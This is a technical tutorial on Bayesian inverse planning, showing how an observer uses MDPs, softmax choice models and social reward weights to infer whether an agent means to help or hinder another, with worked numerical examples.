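# Inferring Whether an Agent Means to Help or Hinder: Inverse Planning with Softmax Choice Models

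## What does it mean to infer that an agent is helping or hindering?

Inverse planning is a way to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The observer, who may be a person or a program, predicts how the agent would behave under each goal it might have, then compares those predictions with its actual behaviour. Psychologists use the method to model how people understand one another, and AI researchers have built programs that use it. Early applications dealt with simple goals, such as reaching a place. Helping and hindering are more complex because they are goals about someone else's goals.

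In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues showed adults short animations of two agents in a two-dimensional maze. In one, a large agent, the actor, pushes a boulder aside and opens the shortest path to a flower for a small agent, the recipient. The recipient then enters the room, and the actor pushes it onto the flower and lets it rest there. The recipient could not have moved the boulder itself, and roughly four in ten of its own moves fail, so it has gained a good deal. The obvious description is that the actor helped.

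That description assumes something about what the recipient wanted. The boulder could move in exactly the same way if the agents had other goals. If the recipient was heading for a tree in another room, the actor has taken the recipient to the wrong place, and the same push is a hindrance. If the actor wanted the flower for itself and the boulder was in its way too, it cleared the path for itself and the recipient benefited by accident.

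Ullman and colleagues count an actor as helping when it acts in order to raise the recipient's chance of reaching its goal, and as hindering when it acts in order to lower that chance. An actor can therefore try to help and fail, or benefit the recipient without meaning to.

### Why a social goal is harder to infer than an object goal

An agent with an object goal wants to reach a thing or a place, such as a flower or a tree in a maze, and an observer can see whether it is getting closer. A social goal refers to another agent's goal, which the observer cannot see directly. If the observer does not know whether the recipient wants the flower or the tree, they cannot predict which way a helpful actor would push. The observer therefore has to infer both agents' goals together, weighing combinations such as a helpful actor with a recipient that wants the flower, or a hostile actor with a recipient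 that wants the tree. This is why the recipient's own movements are evidence about the actor.

Helping does not have a characteristic look either. In the animations of Ullman and colleagues, the actor might push the recipient towards its goal, remove an obstacle, or simply move aside. Pushing requires contact, while moving aside takes the actor away from the recipient, which an actor with no interest in the recipient might also do. Help and hindrance can also consist of the same kind of movement. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, a character struggled to push a boulder up a hill. One actor joined in and pushed it upwards, and another pushed it back down. The first is a helper only because the character evidently wanted to get the boulder to the top.

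### From moving triangles to inverse planning

Psychologists studied this question before inverse planning models existed. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduates a film, about two and a half minutes long, of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but was calling the large triangle "he" by her last sentence.

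Heider and Simmel also noticed how much viewers added to what they saw. When two figures move in single file, the one behind may be chasing the one in front or being led by it. Another group of students watched the film backwards, so that the large triangle went in front, and nine of them clearly named one side as the source of the movement. Four said the small figures were chasing the large triangle, which they tended to describe as timid or as a wrongdoer. Five said the large triangle was leading, including one who took it for a landlord showing prospective tenants round the house. Heider and Simmel concluded, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves". Viewers also drew on the surrounding events and on the character they had already given each figure. Heider and Simmel could not provide a rule connecting a motive to the movements it should produce.

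*Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) offers a candidate for that rule, the principle of rational action, which holds that actions serve to bring about goal states by the most efficient means available. The paper proposes that one-year-olds apply this principle to an action, its end state and the physical constraints before they attribute any thoughts to the agent. The principle explains why a detour round a wall still looks like an attempt to reach what lies behind it, whereas the same detour with no wall looks odd. But the principle is stated in words and gives no numbers, and what an agent has done so far is usually consistent with many goals.

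*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) made the idea quantitative. It compares goal inference to vision, which is sometimes described as "inverse graphics" because computer graphics turns a scene into an image and vision recovers the scene from the image. Planning likewise turns a goal into behaviour, so an observer with a model of planning can run it in reverse to infer the goal. The paper begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have finished an errand that nobody saw, or she may have changed her mind. The paper builds a model for each explanation. The first assumes a single fixed goal and treats every detour as a lapse, the second allows for a stop on the way, and the third allows the goal to change.

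Sixteen people then watched partial paths of an "alien" in a simple space with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. Another sixteen saw whole paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at some earlier point. Fit was measured by the correlation r between a model's predictions and people's ratings, which is 1 when the two have a perfect increasing linear relationship. At its best setting in each experiment, the single-goal model reached 0.83 in the first and 0.60 in the second, the model with stops 0.94 and 0.78, and the model with changing goals 0.98 and 0.95. The second experiment is more informative because, if a path ends at C, the first two models imply that the alien was heading there all along, and people did not reason that way. The samples were small and each score comes from the best of several parameter settings, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.95 is too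 wide for that to matter much. The result also applies to helping, since an actor may start out pursuing its own goal and turn to the recipient halfway.

On the rival view, observers read social goals directly from visible cues, without modeling how the agent plans. *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005) calls whole-body motion a reliable and easily perceived source of information about intentions. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* (Malik and Isik, 2023) defends a modern version of this view, in which a neural network classifies interactions as friendly, neutral or adversarial from the visible relations among agents and objects.

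This line of work first compared the two views on chasing and fleeing. *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) defined an approaching agent as one that loses reward in proportion to its distance from the other agent, measured along the shortest open path, and an avoiding agent as one that gains reward in the same proportion. An avoiding agent stuck in a corner, with its only way out running past its pursuer, does best to head towards the pursuer. Planning predicts this move, while a rule that equates avoidance with growing distance gives the wrong answer.

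Twenty people watched red and green dots make short moves in a grid with a wall across it, and judged whether each dot was approaching or avoiding the other, or said they couldn't tell. In three of the seven layouts the dots made identical movements and only the gaps in the wall differed, yet people's judgements changed. When Red moved towards Green despite having an exit behind it, they were confident that Red was approaching, presumably because a fleeing agent would have used the exit. Without that exit they were unsure. The planning model matched these changes, while the cue-based model, which used distance, gave the same answer for every layout. This is good evidence that people consider what else an agent could have done. It is weaker evidence against cue-based models in general, because the study's own cue models were planners with the planning removed, and a richer set of cues might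 have included the position of the exits.

The experiment also left open whether people assume that each agent predicts the other's moves from the other's goal, and for helping this is the more important question. A planner with this assumption fitted the judgements about as well as one in which each agent expected the other to wander at random. A pursuer needs to know only where its quarry is, which an observer can see, but a helper has to know what the recipient wants. The 2008 paper named helping and hindering as the next goals to model, and Ullman and colleagues modelled them a year later, with an actor that represents the recipient's goal and predicts its plans.

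Part of their motivation was evidence that infants as young as six months tell helpers from hinderers. That evidence is now less secure. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published in 2026, lists five failed replications of the finding that infants prefer helpers, although its own first experiment found the preference at eleven months. The failures concern only what infants prefer, and an infant might recognise hindrance without minding it.

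Researchers have since applied the method well beyond mazes of this kind. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended it to agents that cannot see everything. In their example, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks around the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it around the corner. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so they could not have inferred this from his distance to one. In 2026, Chen, Thomas and colleagues, in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, described inverse planning as a standard cognitive model of how people infer one another's mental states.

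### The tools

To predict what an agent with a given goal would do, the observer needs a description of the agent's situation. The usual one is a Markov decision problem, or MDP:

M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

S is the set of possible states. In the maze, these are all the arrangements of agents and boulder that the walls allow. A is the set of actions: up, down, left, right and stay. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect this probability. R is the reward. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less than immediate ones.

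Reward has two parts, the worth of a state to the agent and the cost of the action:

R(S, A) = r(S) − c(S, A)

The agent's goal determines r, so r is high at the flower for an agent that wants the flower. The action cost c stands for effort, and Ullman and colleagues set it at 1 for a step and 0.1 for staying put. Costs matter a great deal to the inference because an actor that makes an effort to help the recipient gives the observer more evidence of its intentions than one that helps without effort.

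Immediate reward is a poor guide to what a sensible agent will do. Pushing a boulder brings nothing at first except the cost of the push, and the benefit comes several steps later. The action value Q therefore adds in the future:

Q(S, A) = R(S, A) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here the value of a state is the total reward, minus costs, that the agent can expect from then on if it continues to plan well. Each candidate goal gives its own set of action values, so moving the boulder may have a high value for a helper and no value for an actor that wants the tree.

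An agent that always took the action with the highest Q would be easy to predict and unlike anybody real. It would also make the inference brittle, since a single misstep would rule out the true goal for good. The softmax choice model lets the agent err, and makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

P(A | S, G) = exp(β Q(S, A)) ÷ (sum of exp(β Q(S, A′)) over all available actions A′)

The left-hand side is the probability of action A in state S, given goal G. The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the agent picks its best action.

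Suppose an actor can either push the boulder or stay put, and under the goal of helping, pushing has an action value of 3 and staying has a value of 2. With β = 0, the actor ignores the values and pushes half the time. It pushes 73 per cent of the time with β = 1, 88 per cent with β = 2, and more than 99 per cent with β = 5. For a given β, the percentage depends only on the difference between the two values, so values of 103 and 102 would give the same results.

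Papers use inconsistent names and signs for the softmax rule. Baker and colleagues in 2007 called it a Boltzmann policy, after the formula in physics, where temperature stands for disorder and β is the inverse of temperature. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) nevertheless calls β the "temperature". It also puts a minus sign in front of β because its Q̂ measures the cost of the best plan, so a lower number is better. In both papers, a higher β means a more reliable agent.

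The remaining terms belong to the observer. The prior is the probability of each goal before the actor has done anything:

P(G)

The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if that goal were the true one, and the softmax rule supplies it:

P(actions | states, G)

The posterior is the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the actions. Bayes' rule obtains it from the other two, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

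P(G | actions, states) ∝ P(actions | states, G) × P(G)

Since the posteriors of all the candidate goals must add up to 1, an action supports a goal only to the extent that other goals make the action less likely. The inference also depends on which actions the observer thinks were available. Chen and colleagues give the example of two people sharing a burrito, which suggests that they are close, unless the food truck was about to shut or they had run out of money. In the maze, if an actor pushes the boulder when it could have walked straight to the tree, the push is good evidence that the tree is not its goal. If the boulder blocked the only way to the tree, an actor heading there would have pushed it too.

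## How can helping and hindering be written as goals?

An observer who wants to predict what a helpful actor will do first has to specify what earns that actor reward. Ullman and colleagues made the actor's reward depend on the recipient's:

R_actor = ρ × E[R_recipient] − c_actor

E[R_recipient] is the reward the actor expects the recipient to get this turn, and c_actor is the effort of the actor's own move. The social weight ρ sets how much the actor cares about the recipient compared with its own effort. Planning determines which kind of help raises the recipient's reward with the least effort in a given maze, since the formula does not specify any particular movement.

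In the recipient's own reward, Ullman and colleagues let the worth of a position fall with distance from the goal:

r = max(w × (1 − d ÷ δ), 0)

Here w is the worth of the goal, d is the length of the shortest open path to it, and δ is how far the benefit reaches. (The paper writes w as another ρ, with a different subscript.) A drinking fountain is useful only to someone standing next to it, so its δ is small, whereas people can enjoy a flower from some way off. The value of δ affects what counts as help. If δ is 0.5, the recipient gains nothing until it is on the flower. If δ is 10.5, each step closer is worth about a tenth of w per turn, so an actor that pushes the recipient halfway and then leaves has already done it some good.

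The actor doesn't know the recipient's next move, so it averages the recipient's reward over the possible moves, using a softmax model of how the recipient chooses. Suppose the recipient is on a flower worth 1. Staying subtracts 0.1, leaving a reward of 0.9, while stepping off subtracts 1, leaving nothing. If the actor gives staying a probability of 0.9, the recipient's expected reward is 0.81. The recipient has no comparable model of the actor and treats the actor's moves as random, so it can't anticipate help or a blockade.

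The recipient's gains raise the actor's reward when ρ is positive and lower it when ρ is negative. Since the recipient's reward also accounts for the effort it spends, a hindering actor gains when the recipient wastes effort as well as when it fails. If ρ = −3 and each step lowers the recipient's reward by 1, the actor gains 3 for every step the recipient takes through an empty room.

The size of ρ determines how much effort the actor will make. Suppose that clearing a boulder takes the actor six steps and gets the recipient to a flower worth 1 two turns sooner. In each of those two turns, the recipient gets 0.9 for resting on the flower instead of losing 1 for taking a step, so it gains 3.8 in all. The actor loses 0.9 more per turn by moving than by standing still, or 5.4 over six turns. With ρ = 1, the recipient's gain counts for less than the actor's loss, so the actor stays where it is.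 With ρ = 3, the gain counts for 11.4, so the actor clears the boulder. (Discounting and failed moves would change the figures a little.) An actor that does nothing may therefore still have a weak goal of helping. Ullman and colleagues allowed for strengths from 1 to 9.

When ρ = 0, only the penalty for moving remains, so the actor's best plan is never to move. But indifferent agents are usually busy with something else, so Ullman and colleagues gave such an actor an ordinary object goal instead of a social one. Their actor has only one goal at a time, which is to reach the flower, reach the tree, help, or hinder.

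### Can the actor want something for itself as well?

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, a benchmark of animated social scenes, put both kinds of goal into one formula:

R_actor = (1 − |α|) × R(own goal) + α × R(recipient's goal) + C

Here α plays the same role as ρ, and C stands for the action cost, presumably as a negative number since the formula adds it. α can only be −1, 0 or 1. At 0 the actor pursues only its own goal. At 1 it cares only about the recipient's success, and at −1 only about the recipient's failure. In practice this is the same either/or choice as in the 2009 model. Fractional values would allow mixtures, but an actor could then care more about the recipient only by caring less about its own goal.

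Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, removed this trade-off. They reused the 2009 maze, with a robot as the actor and a cube of cheese as the recipient. They present their model as that of Ullman and colleagues, but their robot can want a tile for itself and have a social weight at the same time:

R_actor = r(own tile) + ρ × R_recipient − c_actor

The robot may want the pink tile, the green tile or neither, and its ρ may be −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3. The cheese wants one of the two tiles. The observer therefore considers 30 combinations. The 2009 model had eight, not counting variation in the strength of the rewards.

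The choice of formula matters when the actor is standing on a tile that the recipient wants. The actor may be hostile, or it may simply want the tile. Suppose the tile is worth 1 per turn to any agent that wants it and is on it, and ignore action costs. The actor's reward per turn then depends on its goals as follows:

| Actor's goals | Sit on the tile | Pen the recipient in a corner | Step aside and let it in |
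|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the tile, ρ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants no tile, ρ = −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wants the tile, ρ = −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wants the tile, ρ = 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A selfish actor and a purely hostile one both prefer sitting on the tile to stepping aside, and by the same margin. Penning the recipient into the corner satisfies the hostile actor just as well as sitting on the tile, but the selfish actor gains nothing from it. An observer who assumes the actor has only one of these goals can therefore tell them apart if the actor leaves the tile and blocks the recipient somewhere else. But this observer treats selfishness and hostility as competing explanations, so any sign that the actor wants the tile makes hostility less likely. The model can't represent an actor with both goals, such as a child who wants a chair and also wants her brother not to have it.

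With the formula of Chandra and colleagues, the observer can infer the two motives separately. An actor that sits on the tile probably wants it, but it may or may not be hostile, because an actor that wants the tile will sit there whether ρ is 0 or −1. Strong goodwill becomes unlikely, because an actor with ρ = 3 would have given up its place. To tell selfishness from hostility, the observer needs a situation in which they lead to different actions, such as one where the recipient is heading for another tile.

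The combined formula seems the better default. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, argue for it on the ground that someone who decides to help another still has other concerns. The 2009 experiment can't show whether observers assume this, because participants had to choose one of four goals for the actor and could not answer "both".

### What if the recipient has social goals too?

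So far the recipient has wanted only flowers and tiles. If it also wants to help or hinder the actor, each agent's reward depends on the other's, and the definition threatens to go round in a circle. Tejwani and colleagues avoid this with a "social MDP", which builds up the reward in levels:

R_actor at level n = r_actor + ρ × (estimated R_recipient at level n − 1) − c_actor

At level 0 an agent has only its own goal. At level 1 it also cares about the recipient's own goal, and can help or hinder. At level 2, the highest level Tejwani and colleagues consider, it allows that the recipient may be trying to help or hinder it in turn.

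Multiplying out the level 2 reward shows what the recursion does. Let ρ₁ be the actor's weight on the recipient and ρ₂ the recipient's weight on the actor. Leaving out action costs:

R_actor = (1 + ρ₁ρ₂) × r_actor + ρ₁ × r_recipient

The actor's own goal counts double if both weights are 1, because its success also pleases a friend whose pleasure it shares, or if both are −1, because its success annoys an enemy. If the actor's weight is 1 and the recipient's is −1, the actor stops caring about its own goal, and raising the actor's weight to 2 makes it prefer to fail. This is a strange model of kindness, and it arises because the actor values the recipient's whole reward, including the recipient's wish for the actor to fail. One remedy would be to let the actor value only the recipient's own goal. The framework allows this because it permits any function of the other agent's reward, although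 Tejwani and colleagues tried only multiplication by a weight. Stopping at a fixed level also keeps the reward finite, because the extra terms never shrink as levels are added if ρ₁ρ₂ is 1 or more.

The recursion also changes how the recipient behaves. In one scenario, a yellow robot wants to water a tree. It can move a yellow watering can easily and a red one only with difficulty. A red robot tries to help by moving a can towards the tree. At level 1, the yellow robot assumes that the red robot has no social goal and follows it around. At level 2, it recognises the help and goes to meet the red robot further along its route. When the red robot is hostile, the level 1 yellow robot keeps struggling for the yellow can, but at level 2 it gives up and takes the red can.

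Twelve people and several models rated the agents' social goals in 196 videos of such scenes. The social MDP's ratings have a correlation of 0.83 with people's in the paper's table, against 0.76 for the 2009 model, but the paper's text gives 0.89 and 0.81. The advantage is modest either way, and Tejwani and colleagues made the videos with the social MDP, which may have raised its score. In the five scenarios they examine closely, the models' ratings are similar for level 1 agents and differ for level 2 agents, so the recursion probably accounts for part of the gap.

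### Hard cases

An actor can shorten a journey that the recipient would have completed anyway. This does not raise the recipient's chance of reaching its goal, so it is not help under the verbal definition of Ullman and colleagues. It does count as help under their broader formula, because the saved steps increase the recipient's reward.

Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, give a broader account in which a helper aims to raise another agent's utility above what that agent would get unaided, either by increasing its rewards or by lowering its costs. They contrast this with helping as "enabling", where all that matters is making the goal reachable, and they found some evidence for the utility-based account in three-year-olds. They also separate helping from joint action, in which everyone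 benefits from the shared outcome. If two people carry a sofa that they both want moved, their effort can be explained without a positive ρ.

The PHASE formula handles help that saves effort less well because it leaves out the recipient's effort. Clearing a path still counts as help, since the recipient arrives sooner and collects its reward for longer, but taking over a heavy load doesn't count if the recipient arrives when it would have anyway.

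The 2009 formula can also give too much weight to the actor's effort. In one animation, the recipient is already close to the flower when the actor comes up from below, pushes it one step closer and goes off to the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not strong evidence, because the recipient was so near its goal that a helpful actor could have avoided the cost of moving by staying put. Perhaps viewers thought a single step had almost no cost, in which case the assumed costs need to change but the definition does not.

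Goals that the recipient will probably never reach are a more serious problem. Suppose that reaching the flower is worth a total of 100 to the recipient, and that the actor can raise the chance of this from 1 to 2 per cent with a push that reduces its own reward by 5. The recipient's expected gain is 1, so an actor with ρ = 1 would do nothing, while one with ρ = 9 would push. An observer who uses the formula and sees the push must conclude that the actor cares a great deal about the recipient, even though it may only be doing what most decent people would do.

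Ullman and colleagues acknowledge that people often help with goals they don't expect to be met. They suggest that a helper's utility might depend on the recipient's value function, meaning its expected future rewards, as well as on the recipient's reward this turn. If the actor's reward included the recipient's value, improving the recipient's position would increase the actor's reward on every turn the improvement lasted. In the example, the push raises the recipient's value from 1 to 2. Ten turns in the better position would give an actor with ρ = 1 an extra 10, more than the cost of the push, even if the recipient never reaches its goal.

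The suggestion has two problems. If a goal can't be reached, its value is zero wherever the recipient stands, so the suggestion can't explain why an actor would help with an impossible task unless the actor adopts the recipient's overoptimistic estimate of that value. And if reaching the goal ends the episode, an actor rewarded when the recipient is in a promising position might do best by keeping the recipient one step short of the goal.

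The actor may also be wrong about what the recipient wants. For example, the recipient is heading for the green tile, but the actor believes it wants the pink one and pushes it there. The formula can handle this because E[R_recipient] is the actor's own expectation, so the push counts as help, with a positive ρ, when calculated for the goal the actor has in mind. But the observer then has to infer the actor's belief as well as its social weight, and the 2009 model, PHASE and the model of Chandra and colleagues all assume that the actor knows the recipient's goal.

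Chandra and colleagues generated an animation of such a misunderstanding by searching for a sequence of moves that their observer model would classify as hindering if the cheese wanted green and as helping if it wanted pink. Once the model infers that the cheese wants green, it classifies the well-meaning robot as hindering, so human viewers have to infer the misunderstanding themselves. The social MDP handles such misunderstandings better because its reward depends on the actor's estimate of the recipient's goals. This estimate initially gives each goal equal probability and changes as the recipient acts, so an actor can guess wrongly and help with the wrong thing.

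Finally, an actor may help for selfish reasons. Suppose it clears the recipient's path to the flower so that the recipient will go there and leave the tree free. In the formulas that allow the actor a goal of its own, this actor wants the tree and has ρ = 0. That seems to describe its motives correctly, although the verbal definition counts it as a helper because it acted to get the recipient to the flower. The observer can reach this conclusion only if the candidate goals include the actor's own. Otherwise, a positive ρ may be the best remaining explanation.

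The formula must change to cover an actor that helps for the sake of its reputation, because that actor's payoff depends on other people's opinions of it. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* describes a suitable model, which he developed to explain how people divide the proceeds of joint work. Its agents anticipate what others will infer about them from their choices, and their utility includes a separately weighted term for this anticipated judgement. With such a term in the helping formula, an actor with ρ = 0 could still go out of its way for the recipient whenever it had an audience. The observer would learn most about such an actor from what it does when it thinks nobody is watching.

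## How does the observer get from actions to a probability?

Once formulas define helping and hindering, most of the observer's work is planning. A helpful or hostile actor chooses its moves based on what it expects the recipient to do next, so the observer has to predict the recipient before predicting the actor. The procedure below comes from Ullman and colleagues, with details from Chandra and colleagues.

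### Two planning problems

The observer begins with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis H combines a goal for the recipient, a goal for the actor and a social weight:

H = (G_recipient, G_actor, ρ)

Next, the observer solves the recipient's planning problem, once for each goal the recipient might have. Since the recipient treats the actor's moves as random, averaging over them turns a world with two agents into a world with one:

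T_recipient(S′ | S, A_recipient) = sum over A_actor of P_random(A_actor | S) × T(S′ | S, A_recipient, A_actor)

Chandra and colleagues give each of the actor's moves the same probability. Ullman and colleagues make the probability of a move depend on its cost, c, but their printed formula, exp(β × c), makes higher-cost moves more likely. With their costs and β = 2, the recipient would expect the actor to stand still 4 per cent of the time. They presumably intended a minus sign, which raises the figure to 60 per cent.

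The recipient's action values then follow from two equations:

Q_recipient(S, A) = R_recipient(S, A) + γ × (sum over S′ of T_recipient(S′ | S, A) × V(S′))

V(S) = the largest Q_recipient(S, A) among the available actions

Each state's value depends on the values of its neighbours, so the observer computes them all together, using a method called value iteration. The method starts with a guess, such as zero everywhere, and applies both equations to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each pass spreads the flower's value one step further into the maze. Both papers set γ at 0.99, so a reward ten turns away keeps about 90 per cent of its value.

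Softmax turns these values into a prediction of what the recipient will do:

P(A_recipient | S, G_recipient) ∝ exp(β Q_recipient(S, A_recipient))

The actor's planning problem uses this prediction twice. It supplies the expected reward E[R_recipient] in the actor's reward formula, and it determines where the recipient is likely to be next turn:

E[R_recipient] = sum over A_recipient of P(A_recipient | S, G_recipient) × R_recipient(S, A_recipient)

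T_actor(S′ | S, A_actor) = sum over A_recipient of P(A_recipient | S, G_recipient) × T(S′ | S, A_recipient, A_actor)

If the hypothesis gives the actor a goal of its own, the observer uses the reward for that goal, or adds it to the social reward in the version of Chandra and colleagues. Value iteration produces the actor's action values, once for each hypothesis, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

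P(A_actor | S, H) ∝ exp(β Q_actor(S, A_actor))

The recursion stops here. The actor predicts the recipient, but the recipient does not ask what the actor wants.

Other models end the regress at different points. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) models agents that share a kitchen and must divide up the work. Each agent predicts the others as if they expected everyone else to stand still, then plans its own best response. When two agents work on the same task, each imagines a single planner controlling both of them, which avoids the regress altogether. Joint planning suits cooks who want the same meal, but a hindering actor and its victim have no joint plan. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021) extends the social MDP, in which the designer chooses the highest level of reasoning in advance.

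Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use an equilibrium instead of a bottom level. Each agent's softmax choices must be the correct response to the others' softmax choices, so no agent has a naive view of another. This assumption is more natural for people who know each other well, and the paper assumes that the agents know one another's rewards. But the observer can no longer solve for the recipient first and the actor second, because each solution depends on the other.

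### From predictions to a posterior

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the product of the probabilities it gave to each observed action:

P(actions | H) = product over turns t of P(A_recipient at t | S at t, G_recipient) × P(A_actor at t | S at t, H)

Multiplying the action probabilities treats each choice as independent of the others once the goal and the state are fixed. But an actor that has misjudged the maze will probably repeat its mistake, and the product then counts one error several times.

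The formula also assumes that the observer can see actions. In the maze, a recipient that hasn't moved may have chosen to stay or may have tried to leave and failed. An observer who sees only positions has to sum the probabilities of all the actions that could have led to the observed position, each weighted by its chance of leading there.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior for each hypothesis:

P(H | actions) = P(actions | H) × P(H) ÷ (sum of P(actions | H′) × P(H′) over all hypotheses H′)

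After each new action, the observer can multiply the current probabilities by the new likelihoods and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives the same answer as recalculating from all the actions so far.

The observer wants to know whether the actor is helping, whatever the recipient's goal and however much the actor cares. They therefore add up the hypotheses that agree on the actor's goal:

P(G_actor | actions) = sum over G_recipient and ρ of P(G_recipient, G_actor, ρ | actions)

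Ullman and colleagues also sum over the value of the object goal, from 0.5 to 2.5, and over how far its benefit extends. They chose ranges that fitted their animations well, which probably makes the model look slightly better when they compare it with people.

### A worked example

Suppose the actor can clear the recipient's path, stay where it is, or block the path. The observer has already solved the recipient's planning problem and found that the recipient's expected reward is 2 if the actor clears the path, 1 if it stays and 0 if it blocks. Clearing or blocking reduces the actor's own reward by 0.5, and staying doesn't change it. The actor may be helping (ρ = 1), indifferent (ρ = 0) or hindering (ρ = −1), and the observer gives each possibility a prior probability of one third. To keep the example to a single turn, the indifferent actor has no goal of its own.

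With no later turns to consider, the action value is ρ times the recipient's expected reward, minus the cost:

| Actor's goal | Clear | Stay | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Indifferent | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Hinder | −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 | −1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

With β = 2, the observer doubles each value and takes the exponential. The last column is the softmax sum, and all figures are rounded:

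| Actor's goal | Clear | Stay | Block | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | exp(3) = 20.086 | exp(2) = 7.389 | exp(−1) = 0.368 | 27.842 |
| Indifferent | exp(−1) = 0.368 | exp(0) = 1 | exp(−1) = 0.368 | 1.736 |
| Hinder | exp(−5) = 0.007 | exp(−2) = 0.135 | exp(−1) = 0.368 | 0.510 |

Dividing each entry by the sum of its row gives the action probabilities:

| Actor's goal | Clear | Stay | Block |
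|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| Indifferent | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Hinder | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.721 |

Now the actor clears the path. The equal priors cancel, so the observer only needs the "Clear" column, which adds up to 0.947. Dividing each entry by this total gives 0.76 for helping, 0.22 for indifference and 0.01 for hindering. Indifference remains plausible because, under softmax, an indifferent actor clears the path about one time in five even with no reason to.

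If the actor stays instead, the observer uses the "Stay" column, which adds up to 1.107, and the posteriors are 0.24 for helping, 0.52 for indifference and 0.24 for hindering. Staying favours indifference because it is the best action only for an actor that doesn't care. It doesn't help the observer tell a helper from a hinderer, since each gives up 0.5 by staying.

So far the observer has known how much a helpful or hostile actor would care. Suppose instead that the weight ρ is equally likely to be 1 or 3 for a helper, and −1 or −3 for a hinderer. An actor with ρ = 3 clears the path 99 per cent of the time, so the average probability of clearing under helping rises to 0.86, and the posterior for helping after one "clear" is now 0.80. Staying becomes stronger evidence of indifference, giving it a posterior of 0.68, because an actor that cared a lot would almost certainly have done something.

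The result also depends on how the observer divides the prior. Ullman and colleagues divided it equally among goals, as in the calculation above, while Chandra and colleagues divided it equally among hypotheses. With five possible weights, indifference then starts at one fifth and helping at two fifths, and one "stay" in the example leaves indifference at 0.51 instead of 0.68. Adding finer gradations of kindness and hostility would lower the probability of indifference further, even though nothing about the actor would have changed.

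The observer may not know what the recipient wants either. Suppose that pushing the boulder away from the flower makes it block the tree. That push gives the recipient 2 if it wants the flower and 0 if it wants the tree, and pushing the boulder the other way does the reverse. If both goals are equally likely, then after seeing a push that clears the way to the flower, the observer assigns a probability of 0.39 to helping, 0.39 to hindering and 0.22 to indifference. The observer has learned that the actor probably cares what happens to the recipient, but not whether it means to help or hinder.

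One step by the recipient can remove much of the uncertainty about its goal. Suppose a step towards the flower is worth 1 more than a step towards the tree if the recipient wants the flower, and 1 less if it wants the tree. With β = 2, one step towards the flower raises the probability that the recipient wants the flower from 0.50 to 0.88. If the actor then makes the same push, the probability that it means to help is 0.67, and the probability that it means to hinder is 0.10.

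### Adding up evidence

For longer sequences it is easier to compare two hypotheses at a time. Dividing Bayes' rule for G₁ by Bayes' rule for G₂ removes the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(G₁ | actions) ÷ P(G₂ | actions)] = log [P(G₁) ÷ P(G₂)] + sum over turns t of log [P(A at t | S at t, G₁) ÷ P(A at t | S at t, G₂)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is positive when G₁ is more probable and negative when G₂ is. Each action adds its own term, so the observer can keep a running total. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) splits the comparison into one term for all the earlier steps and another for the latest action. The terms simply add up only when each hypothesis is complete. If the recipient's goal or ρ is unknown, the observer has to keep a separate total for every combination of possible values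 and sum over the hypotheses afterwards.

In the example, with natural logarithms, each "clear" adds 1.22 to the log-odds of helping against indifference, each "stay" subtracts 0.78 and each "block" subtracts 2.78. If the same situation comes up twice and the actor clears both times, the total is 2.45 and the probability of helping rises to 0.92. One "clear" and two "stays" total −0.33, so indifference is more probable than helping.

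The situation in a real maze usually changes, and once the path is clear, a helper may have nothing left to do. Staying put is then no longer evidence against its being a helper. Chandra and colleagues show a helpful robot in this position. The cheese is already on the pink tile, where it wants to be, and the robot goes to the green tile and rests there. Their observer model infers that the robot wants green but remains uncertain whether it is friendly, because an indifferent robot would have done the same.

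Substituting the softmax rule shows what each action contributes:

log [P(A | S, G₁) ÷ P(A | S, G₂)] = β × [Q₁(S, A) − Q₂(S, A)] − [log Z₁ − log Z₂]

Z₁ and Z₂ are the softmax sums under the two goals. The first bracket compares how good the action is under each goal, and the second compares how good all the options are. For the action "clear", with helping and indifference as the two goals, the first term is 2 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 4 and the second is 3.33 − 0.55 = 2.78. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.22.

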